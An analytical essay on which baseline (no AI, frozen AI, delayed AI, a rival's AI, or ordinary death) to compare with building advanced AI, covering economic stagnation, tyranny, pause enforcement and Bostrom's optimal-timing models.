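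Ord doesn't estimate this risk separately, but he includes dystopias in a mixed group of dangers with a combined probability of one in 50, so his probability for dystopia outside his AI estimate can be at most 2%. That upper limit is several times the figures from Caplan and 80,000 Hours, but far below the 50% that started the discussion.

### Could growth stop?

Economists have measured one of the forces that could cause stagnation. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), treat economic growth from new ideas as a product:

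growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

In the United States the effective number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity must therefore have fallen, and "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates that it is now about a fortieth of what it was. It halves roughly every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at a steady rate. Particular technologies show the same pattern. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

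Rich countries have kept growing by educating more people and putting a larger share of them into research. That share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. But in most rich countries, women have too few children to replace the present generation. In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall.

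Jones worked out what this could mean in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose that new ideas now raise living standards at a rate g, that the number of researchers shrinks at a rate η, and that β measures how quickly further improvement becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. In a simple version of the model, living standards approach a ceiling at

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times their present level. If every woman had about 1.5 children, population would eventually shrink by around 1% a year. With growth of 2% a year today and β equal to 3, which roughly matches the American evidence, the ceiling is 1.9 times today's level. Living standards would not quite double before progress stopped, and humanity would go on shrinking. If ideas were not becoming harder to find at all, the ceiling would be 7.4 times today's level, but there would still be a ceiling. Jones adds that even good policy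 can fail to avoid this outcome if governments adopt it too late.

The philosopher William MacAskill draws on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks a long stagnation is a serious possibility unless something such as AI takes over much of the research. He is very unsure how long it would last, but argues that even a small chance of a very long stagnation matters a great deal. For example, if stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting two centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is 1,180 years.

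Those years matter to MacAskill mainly because humanity would spend them in danger, with the technology to destroy itself but never the technology to protect itself. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who can't become safe by staying still. The size of the danger depends on whether today's hazards would persist once growth stopped. If they did, and the chance of catastrophe were one in fifteen per century, his example would carry a 22% risk of catastrophe. Putting the expected 1,180 years into the survival formula gives 56%, which is far too high because catastrophe is almost certain long before the end of the ten-thousand-year case, so most of the extra years add almost nothing to the risk.

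### Replies to the forecasts of stagnation

Recent US growth figures don't look like the start of lasting stagnation. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose by about 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, and by about 1.8% a year over the following five years, still a little below the average of about 2.1% since the Second World War. But five years of data can hardly confirm or refute a forecast about the next century, and anyone who uses them to describe a world without advanced AI has to subtract whatever growth AI has produced.

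Thomas Philippon interprets the long slowdown differently in *Additive Growth* (2022), finding that productivity has tended to rise by similar absolute amounts rather than similar percentages. If so, constant percentage growth is the wrong standard, and needing ever more researchers to sustain it would not be a sign that progress is about to stop. Living standards could keep improving, although each year's gain would be a smaller share of the total. This would eventually look like stagnation to someone used to 2% growth, but people would keep gaining new ways to protect themselves.

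The supply of researchers may also last longer than the population figures suggest. Jones points out that many talented people in countries such as China and India, and many women everywhere, have not had the chance to do research. Fertility also varies between groups. The Amish population in North America, for example, doubles about every 20 years. If such groups keep having large families and enough of their children stay in the group, they will eventually make up most of the population, and it will grow again. This could take centuries, and these groups might not produce many scientists.

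The same reasoning applies to how long stagnation could last. If the world contains many independent societies, one with growing research and a growing population would be enough to restart progress, and others would then have a reason to copy it. Permanent stagnation, like Caplan's permanent tyranny, would therefore be much more likely under a world government, which could suppress such a society.

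In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Eli Lifland (elifland, 2022) objects that MacAskill overestimates the risk from stagnation and underestimates the risk that misaligned AI takes over, which MacAskill had put at about 3% this century. The appropriate probability of stagnation is higher for a world without advanced AI than for the world we actually expect. People who expect powerful AI soon have reason to doubt that research will stall, since AI systems could do much of it, but an analyst describing a world without advanced AI has to assume that people will continue to do most of the research.

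The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermist values would make a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war, simply because it had stopped developing technology. This is a fair criticism of definitions as broad as Bostrom's, but it has less force against the climber argument, which assumes that a stagnant world would probably not stay peaceful or survive nearly that long.

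### Turning decline into one number

An analyst can combine these considerations with extinction risk by multiplying three factors:

contribution to the baseline = chance of onset × chance that it lasts × share of future value lost.

The second factor is conditional on the decline having begun, and the third on its having become permanent. The two cases in the table start from the same 30% chance of serious decline this century.

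| Factor | Mostly recoverable decline | Decline that often becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of onset | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that it lasts | 10% | 50% |
| Share of future value lost | 10% | 100% |
| Contribution to the baseline | 0.3% | 15% |

In the first case, nine out of ten declines eventually end, and the tenth leaves a world that is poorer than it could have been but still worth living in. In the second, half the declines lead to something like Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. Two people who agree about the chance of decline can therefore disagree fiftyfold about how much it adds to the baseline.

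The difference affects the timing of AI. In the running example, AI risk takes about 40 years to reach 0.35%, the acceptable level that follows from Ord's estimates for war and disease. Adding the first kind of decline shortens the wait by less than a year. Adding the second raises the acceptable AI risk to 1.9% and shortens the wait by 17 years.

The share of value lost depends on what the bad outcome is compared with. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose the expected value is exactly 10% and a stagnant world would achieve 5%. Stagnation would then lose 95% of the value of the best feasible future, but half of the value MacAskill would otherwise expect. The second comparison is the right one for a choice about AI, because a successful launch gives humanity only a chance at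 the best future.

The harm also depends on how long a tyranny lasts. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes that our species is about 300,000 years old and a typical species lasts about a million. If humanity has 700,000 years left, a thousand-year tyranny would take up 0.14% of that time. With every year weighted equally, Caplan's 5% chance of such a tyranny would reduce the expected value of the future by only 0.007% if humanity recovered fully afterwards, but by the whole 5% if it never recovered. For people alive now, that tyranny would last for the rest of their lives, so on the person-affecting view the decline only has to last a few decades. A national dictatorship also matters on that view in proportion to the number of people under it, so the democracy indices are much more relevant.

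The share of value lost can also exceed 100%. Caplan and 80,000 Hours both suggest that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If a good future is worth 100 and the world that replaces it is worth −50, the loss is 150%. A loss above 100% can't be treated as a probability, so Binder's formula, which includes only success and failure, needs different payoffs for different kinds of failure.

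Whether a decline lasts depends partly on whether people delay advanced AI or never build it. If stagnation sets in only because human researchers have run out of easy ideas, advanced AI might end it even if it came later. A pause of ten or thirty years would then only delay the benefits. The 50% in the second case is much too high for a short pause, but it could be reasonable for a world that never builds advanced AI. It could also be reasonable for a long pause if decline might destroy the ability to build AI at all, as Alexander feared regulation might.

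Of the three factors, the chance that a decline lasts has the least evidence behind it. The indices and the research on productivity give some idea of how often decline begins. Disputes about the share of value lost are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. Whether a decline lasts is a factual question, but there are almost no relevant cases. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but both regimes had many foreign rivals. No regime has governed the whole planet, and world population has not yet begun the long decline that Jones describes. Choosing 50% instead of 10% for this chance multiplies the contribution by five, and there is very little historical evidence to show which is closer.

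## Is the right alternative no AI, frozen AI or slower AI?

Tyranny or stagnation is more likely to last in a world that gives up advanced AI for good than in one that only delays it. An analyst therefore has to decide which of these worlds to compare with one that builds it now. Arguments about AI use at least four baselines, and each fits a different decision.

| Baseline | Decision it fits | Hazards it contains |
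|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI, ever | A permanent worldwide ban | War, disease, tyranny and stagnation for as long as the ban lasts, and the harms of enforcing it |
| AI frozen at present capabilities | A halt of unlimited length that leaves existing systems in use | The same hazards, plus misuse and failures of existing AI |
| Advanced AI some years later | A pause or slowdown by everyone able to build it | Background risk during the delay, the harms of enforcement, and AI risk at the later launch |
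| Advanced AI built by a rival | One company's or country's decision to stop | The rival's AI risk, its use of its lead, and any war over that lead |

### The best forecast of the world without the action

Regulators face the same problem when they estimate what a new rule would achieve. In the United States, Circular A-4, guidelines from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells federal agencies to measure a proposed rule against their best assessment of the world without it. The version in force dates from 2003. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a 2023 revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the older text. The revision also asked for a forecast of the world without the rule, so the change makes little difference here.

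If other technologies, other governments and other AI companies will keep changing, an analyst of AI has to use a forecast as the baseline rather than today's world. Similarly, an agency that wants to limit pollution from coal plants has to allow for the plants that will close anyway and for the owners who will ignore the limit.

Under this test, the right baseline depends on who is choosing. If one company stops, the best forecast is that its competitors carry on. If the American government stops all its companies, the forecast has to include China. Only a choice that binds everyone can lead to slower or frozen AI, and it must bind them permanently if advanced AI is never to be built. A worldwide ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about an even chance of ending within 35 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Even if advocates and opponents called such a ban permanent,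 it would probably only delay advanced AI, and the eventual developer might be less careful.

Under the circular, agencies should also use more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice affects the result. Suppose a company's AI would carry a 20% risk. If the company stops, either a rival builds AI with a 30% risk, or everyone slows down and the risk falls to 10%. Stopping lowers the total risk if the rival is less than 50% likely to go ahead. The company's managers therefore need to know what the rival will do more than they need a better estimate of background risk, which over a short delay is far smaller than these differences.

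If a government proposes a pause, the circular's test makes continued AI development the baseline and the pause the action. Arguments about AI usually assign these roles the other way round, but swapping them doesn't change the difference between the two worlds as long as the analyst describes both completely.

### Why frozen AI and a rival's AI are harder to describe

Unlike a world without AI, a frozen world still includes any harm that existing systems can do. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would let people keep today's chatbots. The danger also depends on when AI stops improving. In Gan's model of the 18 months before AI outperforms top experts, stopping at the weakest system leaves a hazard of about 0.24% a month. That comes to 2.8% a year without further safety research. If safety research continues at its usual pace, the hazard keeps shrinking and totals no more than 2.7%, however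 long the freeze lasts.

Stopping late is much riskier. Just before the end of a full-speed run in the same model, the system that exists at that point would alone have roughly a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month. These figures assume that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance were 10%, the hazard of stopping at the start would be about a thirteenth as large, or 0.2% a year, which is still about three times the background hazard implied by Ord's estimates. Estimating the risk of "frozen AI" therefore requires specifying the date or level of capability at which AI is frozen.

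A rival's pace in AI may depend on what the leader chooses to do. People who say that China would build advanced AI anyway often assume the same schedule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures rest on assumptions about one scenario, but they show why a rival's present speed is a poor forecast of its speed after the leader stops.

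### Risks on both branches

An agency can choose a sensible baseline and still overlook many of its own rule's effects. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a policy aims to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy creates or worsens. A countervailing risk may involve the same kind of harm or a different kind, and it may fall on the same people or on others. Taking aspirin for a headache may cause a stomach ulcer, which is a different harm to the same person. A city that sends its sewage downstream shifts the same harm to other people.

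Both pausing and building AI can trade one risk for another. If one country pauses and a less careful rival launches first, the pause has replaced one risk of extinction with another. If governments create a police state to enforce a pause, they have replaced a risk of extinction with a risk of tyranny. Someone who wants to build AI to prevent engineered pandemics has to weigh the reduction in pandemic risk against the risks of loss of control, AI-assisted weapons and a war over who gets the technology.

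Graham later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, from 2001 to 2006. In a memo to senior officials, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, he introduced the 2003 circular, which directs agencies to look for a rule's countervailing risks and its ancillary benefits, meaning good side effects. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, Graham and Noe (2026) still defend this broad view. They warn that single-mission agencies may suffer from "tunnel vision" and say that weighing costs and benefits is inherently neither for nor against regulation.

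Critics have doubted that analysts apply the method evenly. Richard Revesz, who ran the same office under President Biden, argued with Samuel Rascoff in 2002 that they search much harder for the countervailing risks of regulation than for its ancillary benefits. The same bias could affect arguments about AI. A list of the ways in which a pause might backfire is incomplete without the ways in which it might help with other dangers. For example, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also reduce risks from terrorism and geopolitical instability. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours a halt, unlike Matthew Barnett, who argues against delay.)

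The table shows how much it matters to count both branches. All the numbers are invented except the background risk, which is Alexander's baseline over ten years. The totals are simple sums, so they slightly overstate the combined risk.

| Source of catastrophe | Build now | Delay ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk during the delay | 0% | 6.7% |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | 10% | 5% |
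| Wars or attacks that advanced AI makes possible | 3% | 1% |
| Enforcement of the delay | 0% | 2% |
| Other catastrophes that monitoring prevents | 0% | −1% |
| Total | 13% | 13.7% |

When every item is counted, building now is slightly safer than delay. An advocate of delay who leaves out enforcement gets a risk of 13% for building now and 11.7% for delay, which makes delay look safer. An advocate of speed who leaves out AI-enabled wars and the benefits of monitoring gets 10% for building now and 13.7% for delay, which makes the small advantage of building now look large. With the baseline of one in fifteen per century, the full total for delay falls to 7.7%, and delay is safer even if the analyst leaves out these items.

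### Counting AI's harms as a reason for AI

The most damaging error is to include risk that AI adds in the baseline for a world without AI. Suppose that engineered disease carries a 2% risk over the next decade without advanced AI and a 5% risk with it, because AI helps attackers before it helps defenders. Suppose also that the AI has a 4% chance of escaping control. An analyst who uses 5% as the baseline will conclude that building AI replaces a 5% risk with a 4% one. In fact, building AI raises the total risk from 2% to about 9%.

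Barnett and Scher avoid this by sorting risks according to the policy that produces them. They count terrorist misuse of AI, AI-related war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as dangers of AI development, along with loss of control. They rate each danger as low, mid or high in four possible futures.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
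| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings reflect the judgement of two people who think near-term superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and won't persuade anybody who disputes that. The layout is useful whatever one thinks of the ratings, because it shows the chance of war changing from row to row instead of treating it as fixed. If Barnett and Scher are right that a national project makes war much more likely, advocates of such a project cannot also cite that war as a reason to hurry.

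The choice of baseline can change whether a harm counts against AI or against the alternative. Experts expected the yearly risk of a large epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% with language models as good as top virologists. That increase is a harm of AI if the baseline is a world without such models. But if AI is frozen after they have spread, the whole 1.5% is part of the baseline, and lowering it would count as a benefit of a more advanced system. A risk belongs in the baseline only if it would exist there, which will be hard to judge in practice if AI has some part in any future catastrophe, as Aaronson expects.

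### Mismatched pairs and missing safeguards

Pairing the worst forecast for one branch with the best forecast for the other is also an error. Governments that fail to control war and engineered disease would probably manage AI badly too. For example, a badly governed world might have a background risk of 50% per century and an AI risk of 40%, while a well-governed world might have 7% and 10%. If a successful AI launch would end all other danger, building AI lowers the century's risk by ten percentage points in the badly governed world and raises it by three in the well-governed one.

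An enthusiast who takes the background risk from the bad world and the AI risk from the good one gets a benefit of 40 points. An opponent who does the opposite gets a loss of 33 points. Neither pair describes a world that the analyst expects. Someone might defend the enthusiast's pair by arguing that AI companies are much more competent than governments, or the opponent's by arguing that controlling a superintelligence is much harder than controlling pathogens. But an analyst who picks one number from each column needs to give evidence for such a claim.

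The baseline also has to include what people would do about other dangers while they wait. If better vaccines, arms control and laboratory rules lowered the hazard in Alexander's baseline by 10% a year, ten years of delay would add a risk of 4.3% instead of 6.7%. Supporters of delay can also err, by assuming that governments will adopt every sensible policy. A package of measures that would halve the risk of nuclear war, but has only a 15% chance of adoption, lowers the expected risk by 7.5%. The best forecast weights every safeguard, including those around AI, by its likelihood of adoption.

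### Would enforcing a pause cause war or tyranny?

A pause has to stop people who want to continue, and the means of stopping them can be dangerous. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Governments might bomb a rival's data centres, or a crisis over suspected cheating might get out of control. Within countries, officials might watch their opponents using the powers they need to find hidden computers. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades, which would give such powers time to become permanent. Lock-in is the only danger they rate above low for a halt.

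We can calculate how large these harms must be to outweigh the benefit of a delay. In the running example, AI risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and a ten-year delay raises the chance of reaching safety from 80% to 86% at Alexander's baseline. The delay stops being worthwhile if enforcing it has more than a 7.4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. With a baseline of one in fifteen per century, the limit is 13%. If a treaty among independent countries is enough to enforce the delay, Caplan's 0.1% estimate for lasting world tyranny is far below both limits. His 25% estimate for a world with a single government is above both, although much of that danger lies centuries ahead.

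Supporters of a pause reply that rival countries have restricted weapons and technologies many times without creating a world tyranny. Gan cites American and Soviet limits on strategic arms, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Inspectors counted missiles without a world government, and the proposed checks on AI look fairly similar. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and allow training only in audited places. This would not require monitoring the private lives of ordinary citizens.

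This reply is good evidence against the claim that international controls usually lead to tyranny, but it can't show that the risk is very small. By the rule of three, even twenty comparable treaties without such an outcome would be consistent with a risk of up to 15% for the next one. An AI treaty might also become more intrusive over time, because better methods could let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips. Barnett and Scher list how much computing power needs monitoring after a halt as an open research question.

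Some past efforts to control weapons, however, have involved war or cheating. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by pointing to weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Gan also mentions Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. History therefore gives more reason to add some risk of war and secret development to the baseline than to add a large risk of world tyranny.

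An analyst who counts the full risk of tyranny under a pause also has to count the risk of tyranny under unrestricted AI, because only the difference between the two is an argument against a pause. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of bad lock-in the same for lightly regulated AI as for a halt, and higher for a national race.

### What limits the delay in the 2026 models

Some recent models leave out war, disease and decline. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard from AI will never rise above a ceiling and that AI will never fall more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The 12 months are the estimated time a rival would need to catch up. In Gan's model, all the danger during a pause comes from the AI system already in use.

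Without any safety knowledge, the strongest system in the model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If the research is as productive as Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and a lab devotes all its computing power to it, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as inferred, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the schedule.

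Gan proposes that a lab stop improving its AI for a year and put all its computing power into safety research. The lab then does the development it would otherwise have done, one year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, this development takes only an eighth of the lab's computers instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The policy keeps both promises as long as the research is at least 69% as productive as inferred. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the lab develops at full speed and the research is as productive as inferred. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

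The 8% and 75% are outputs of a scenario that Gan built on the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. If the full-speed risk were below 75%, the required productivity would stay the same, because the ceiling in the scenario falls along with the hazard. Adding the missing background risk changes little, since a year of delay at Alexander's baseline would raise the 8% only to 8.6%. In a model like this, the reason not to wait three years is that the rival would arrive first.

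The companion paper on agreements examines that limit. If one country slows down alone, it can lower the risk from its own AI but raise the risk to the world. This happens in Gan's scenario when the leader adopts a monthly ceiling or has to use older models for its research. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up at a high level of capability. Rules that fix the share of computing power for safety and customers spread the delay more evenly and don't have this effect.

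Two countries that pause together avoid the problem, but each must be able to respond if the other secretly continues. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In the example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and in month 19, when the time falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring begins to cost more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Joint safety research delays this to month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 32, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the beginning.

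Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these limits. The comparison is loose, because Plan A would stop at a higher level of capability and the example assumes a particular rate of growth in computing power. That growth shortens the warning time, so a treaty that also restricted the supply of chips could last longer. An analyst who uses "AI ten years later" as the baseline should still include some chance that the agreement fails partway and a rival builds AI first.

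*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks when governments would want such an agreement. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses with none. The result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, their uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control of it would be. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does.
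- If the fear is weaker, both may prefer a joint pause but race unless they trust each other.
- If they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race.
- If the leader is afraid and the laggard is not, the leader pauses and the laggard races on.

A state considering a pause can use slower AI as its baseline in the first case, and also in the second if it can win its rival's trust. In the other two cases, it has to expect the rival to build AI.

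Pausing carries no risk in the game, so its background risk is in effect zero. We can add some in a simplified version. Let a safe victory be worth 1 to a state, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C, so that C is how many times worse catastrophe is than victory is good. If two equal states both pause for ten years, each has an even chance of winning safely afterwards, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the agreement and is sure to win still runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C and prefers to keep pausing if C is above 2.3. If we add ten years of background risk, and assume that a quick victory would avoid it, C has to be above 2.5 at one in fifteen per century and above 4.6 at Alexander's baseline. Higher background risk therefore makes it harder to hold governments to a pause, but a government that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good would keep to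 the agreement at either baseline.

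## What changes if the baseline is ordinary death?

Nobody doubts that the people now alive will die, whereas estimates of the danger from war, disease and tyranny differ enormously. Bostrom uses these ordinary deaths as the baseline in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes the person-affecting view, so the case against waiting rests mainly on the mortality of living people. The mathematics is close to Binder's, but the hazard is 2.5% a year, more than three times that in Alexander's baseline, and a larger hazard means a shorter wait. With AI risk at 20% and falling by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, compared with about 11 years under Alexander's baseline and about 34 under Ord's.

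### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette goes home healthy. He prefers to compare it to heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. The best time to operate depends on the chance of finding a better surgeon, how long and how well the patient would live afterwards, how much they care about the distant future, and how they feel about gambling with their life. Each of these factors has a counterpart in his models.

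The analogy suits a person better than a species, because humanity can continue through new births even though every living person will die. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues against a pause with a version of Bostrom's slogan, "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The slogan is true if "everyone" means the people alive today, but billions of other people could still be alive after they die.

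### Now or never

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom estimates that people have 40 years left on average without it, which he gets by subtracting the median age (a little over 30) from world life expectancy at birth (73) and rounding. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below 97%.

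The general rule also allows for quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality, the limit falls to 33%.

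The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on these assumptions. Bostrom has told readers that it doesn't show a 97% risk to be acceptable. It leaves out how the risk is distributed and the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. It also treats a failed launch as death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some people, in which case an even higher chance of misalignment would be tolerable. But it might instead keep people alive in misery. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

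### How long to wait

When waiting is an option, the question is how much safer AI becomes in the meantime. Let p₀ be AI risk today and r the rate at which it falls. If the launch happens after t years, a living person can expect

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

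t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243 = 1.074, and t* is 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then AI risk has fallen only to 18.6%. The exact date hardly matters, because waiting until then raises life expectancy only from 1,120 years to 1,121, and any date in the next year and a half gives nearly the same life expectancy.

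The table gives some of the best waiting times that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
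| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is longest when AI risk is high and falls slowly, but not so slowly that waiting is pointless. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the model even at a risk of 95%. This happens only if AI gets safer very slowly or not at all. Waiting then achieves little or nothing, so the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

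### Which death rate?

The best wait is very sensitive to the background death rate. If that rate were halved to m₀ = 0.0125, the expression in brackets would be 2.0, and the best wait would be about six and a half years instead of eight months. The limit for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97% to 94%.

A lower rate makes more sense for short delays. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's 8 billion, whereas a rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The model gets the average lifespan about right but the timing of deaths wrong, because it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, while most real people die old. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, but it overstates the deaths from a delay of a few years about threefold. With m₀ at 0.8%, the formula gives a best wait of about 11 years and an AI risk at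 launch of about 6%. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but eight months is far too short, even for someone who cares only about the living.

We can make this correction because governments register deaths and demographers publish life tables, but no such records exist for the end of civilization. Living people would also die in such a catastrophe, so the two risks should be added together even on the person-affecting view. Adding Ord's one in fifteen per century to a death rate of 0.8% shortens the best wait from 11 years to 10. Adding Alexander's 50% instead, and counting all of it as death, shortens the wait to 5 years.

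AI's effect on mortality is much less certain than mortality itself. The 1,400-year life expectancy is an assumption, and some readers called it arbitrary, but the exact number matters less than whether superintelligence would bring aging under control at all. With Bostrom's original 2.5%, replacing 1,400 years with immortality shortens the best wait only from eight months to five. But if AI extended life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, the best wait would be nearly 11 years.

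### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. The table shows their effect when AI risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
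| Aversion to gambling with lifespan as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years without it is worth about 18. Superintelligence then makes life expectancy less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, and the now-or-never limit drops to 44% from the 97% that applies without discounting.

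A better life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if AI risk were above 34%, because people would still do better to wait while AI is quickly getting safer. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch when life afterwards would be much better, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

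The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure taken from studies of how people value extra years of life. This lengthens most waits by no more than a year or two, less than correcting the death rate does.

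### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his main example, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. Nearly half of the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years. Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which progress slows. The lengths therefore depend mostly on the schedule he assumed, and he has no data for it.

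If a pause is worth most at the end, it can make sense to hurry through the earlier stages. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment. Suppose superintelligence would normally be ready in 20 years, AI risk is 50% today, and that risk would fall by 5% a year until the system was ready. If developers could have the system now, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and launch almost 19 years early, with AI risk at about 26%. If they instead took the full 20 years and then paused for the best length of time, the risk at launch would be about 10%. On the person-affecting view, the deaths avoided by launching early can outweigh the extra 16 percentage points of risk. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would strongly prefer the later launch.

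Gan also allows for safety research to be more productive at a later stage of AI development, but counts the risk of reaching that stage, which a late pause does not reduce. Bostrom places all the AI risk at launch, and so assumes that development before launch carries none.

He considers that the approach to superintelligence could change ordinary mortality. Systems slightly weaker than superintelligence might raise it by helping people make bioweapons or start wars, or lower it by helping doctors. He thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, because new medicines need long trials. The table shows the best pause in his main example under different death rates.

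| Yearly death rate during the pause | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (doubled) | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 40 (standard) | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 1 in 1,400, discounting at 1.5% instead of 3% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

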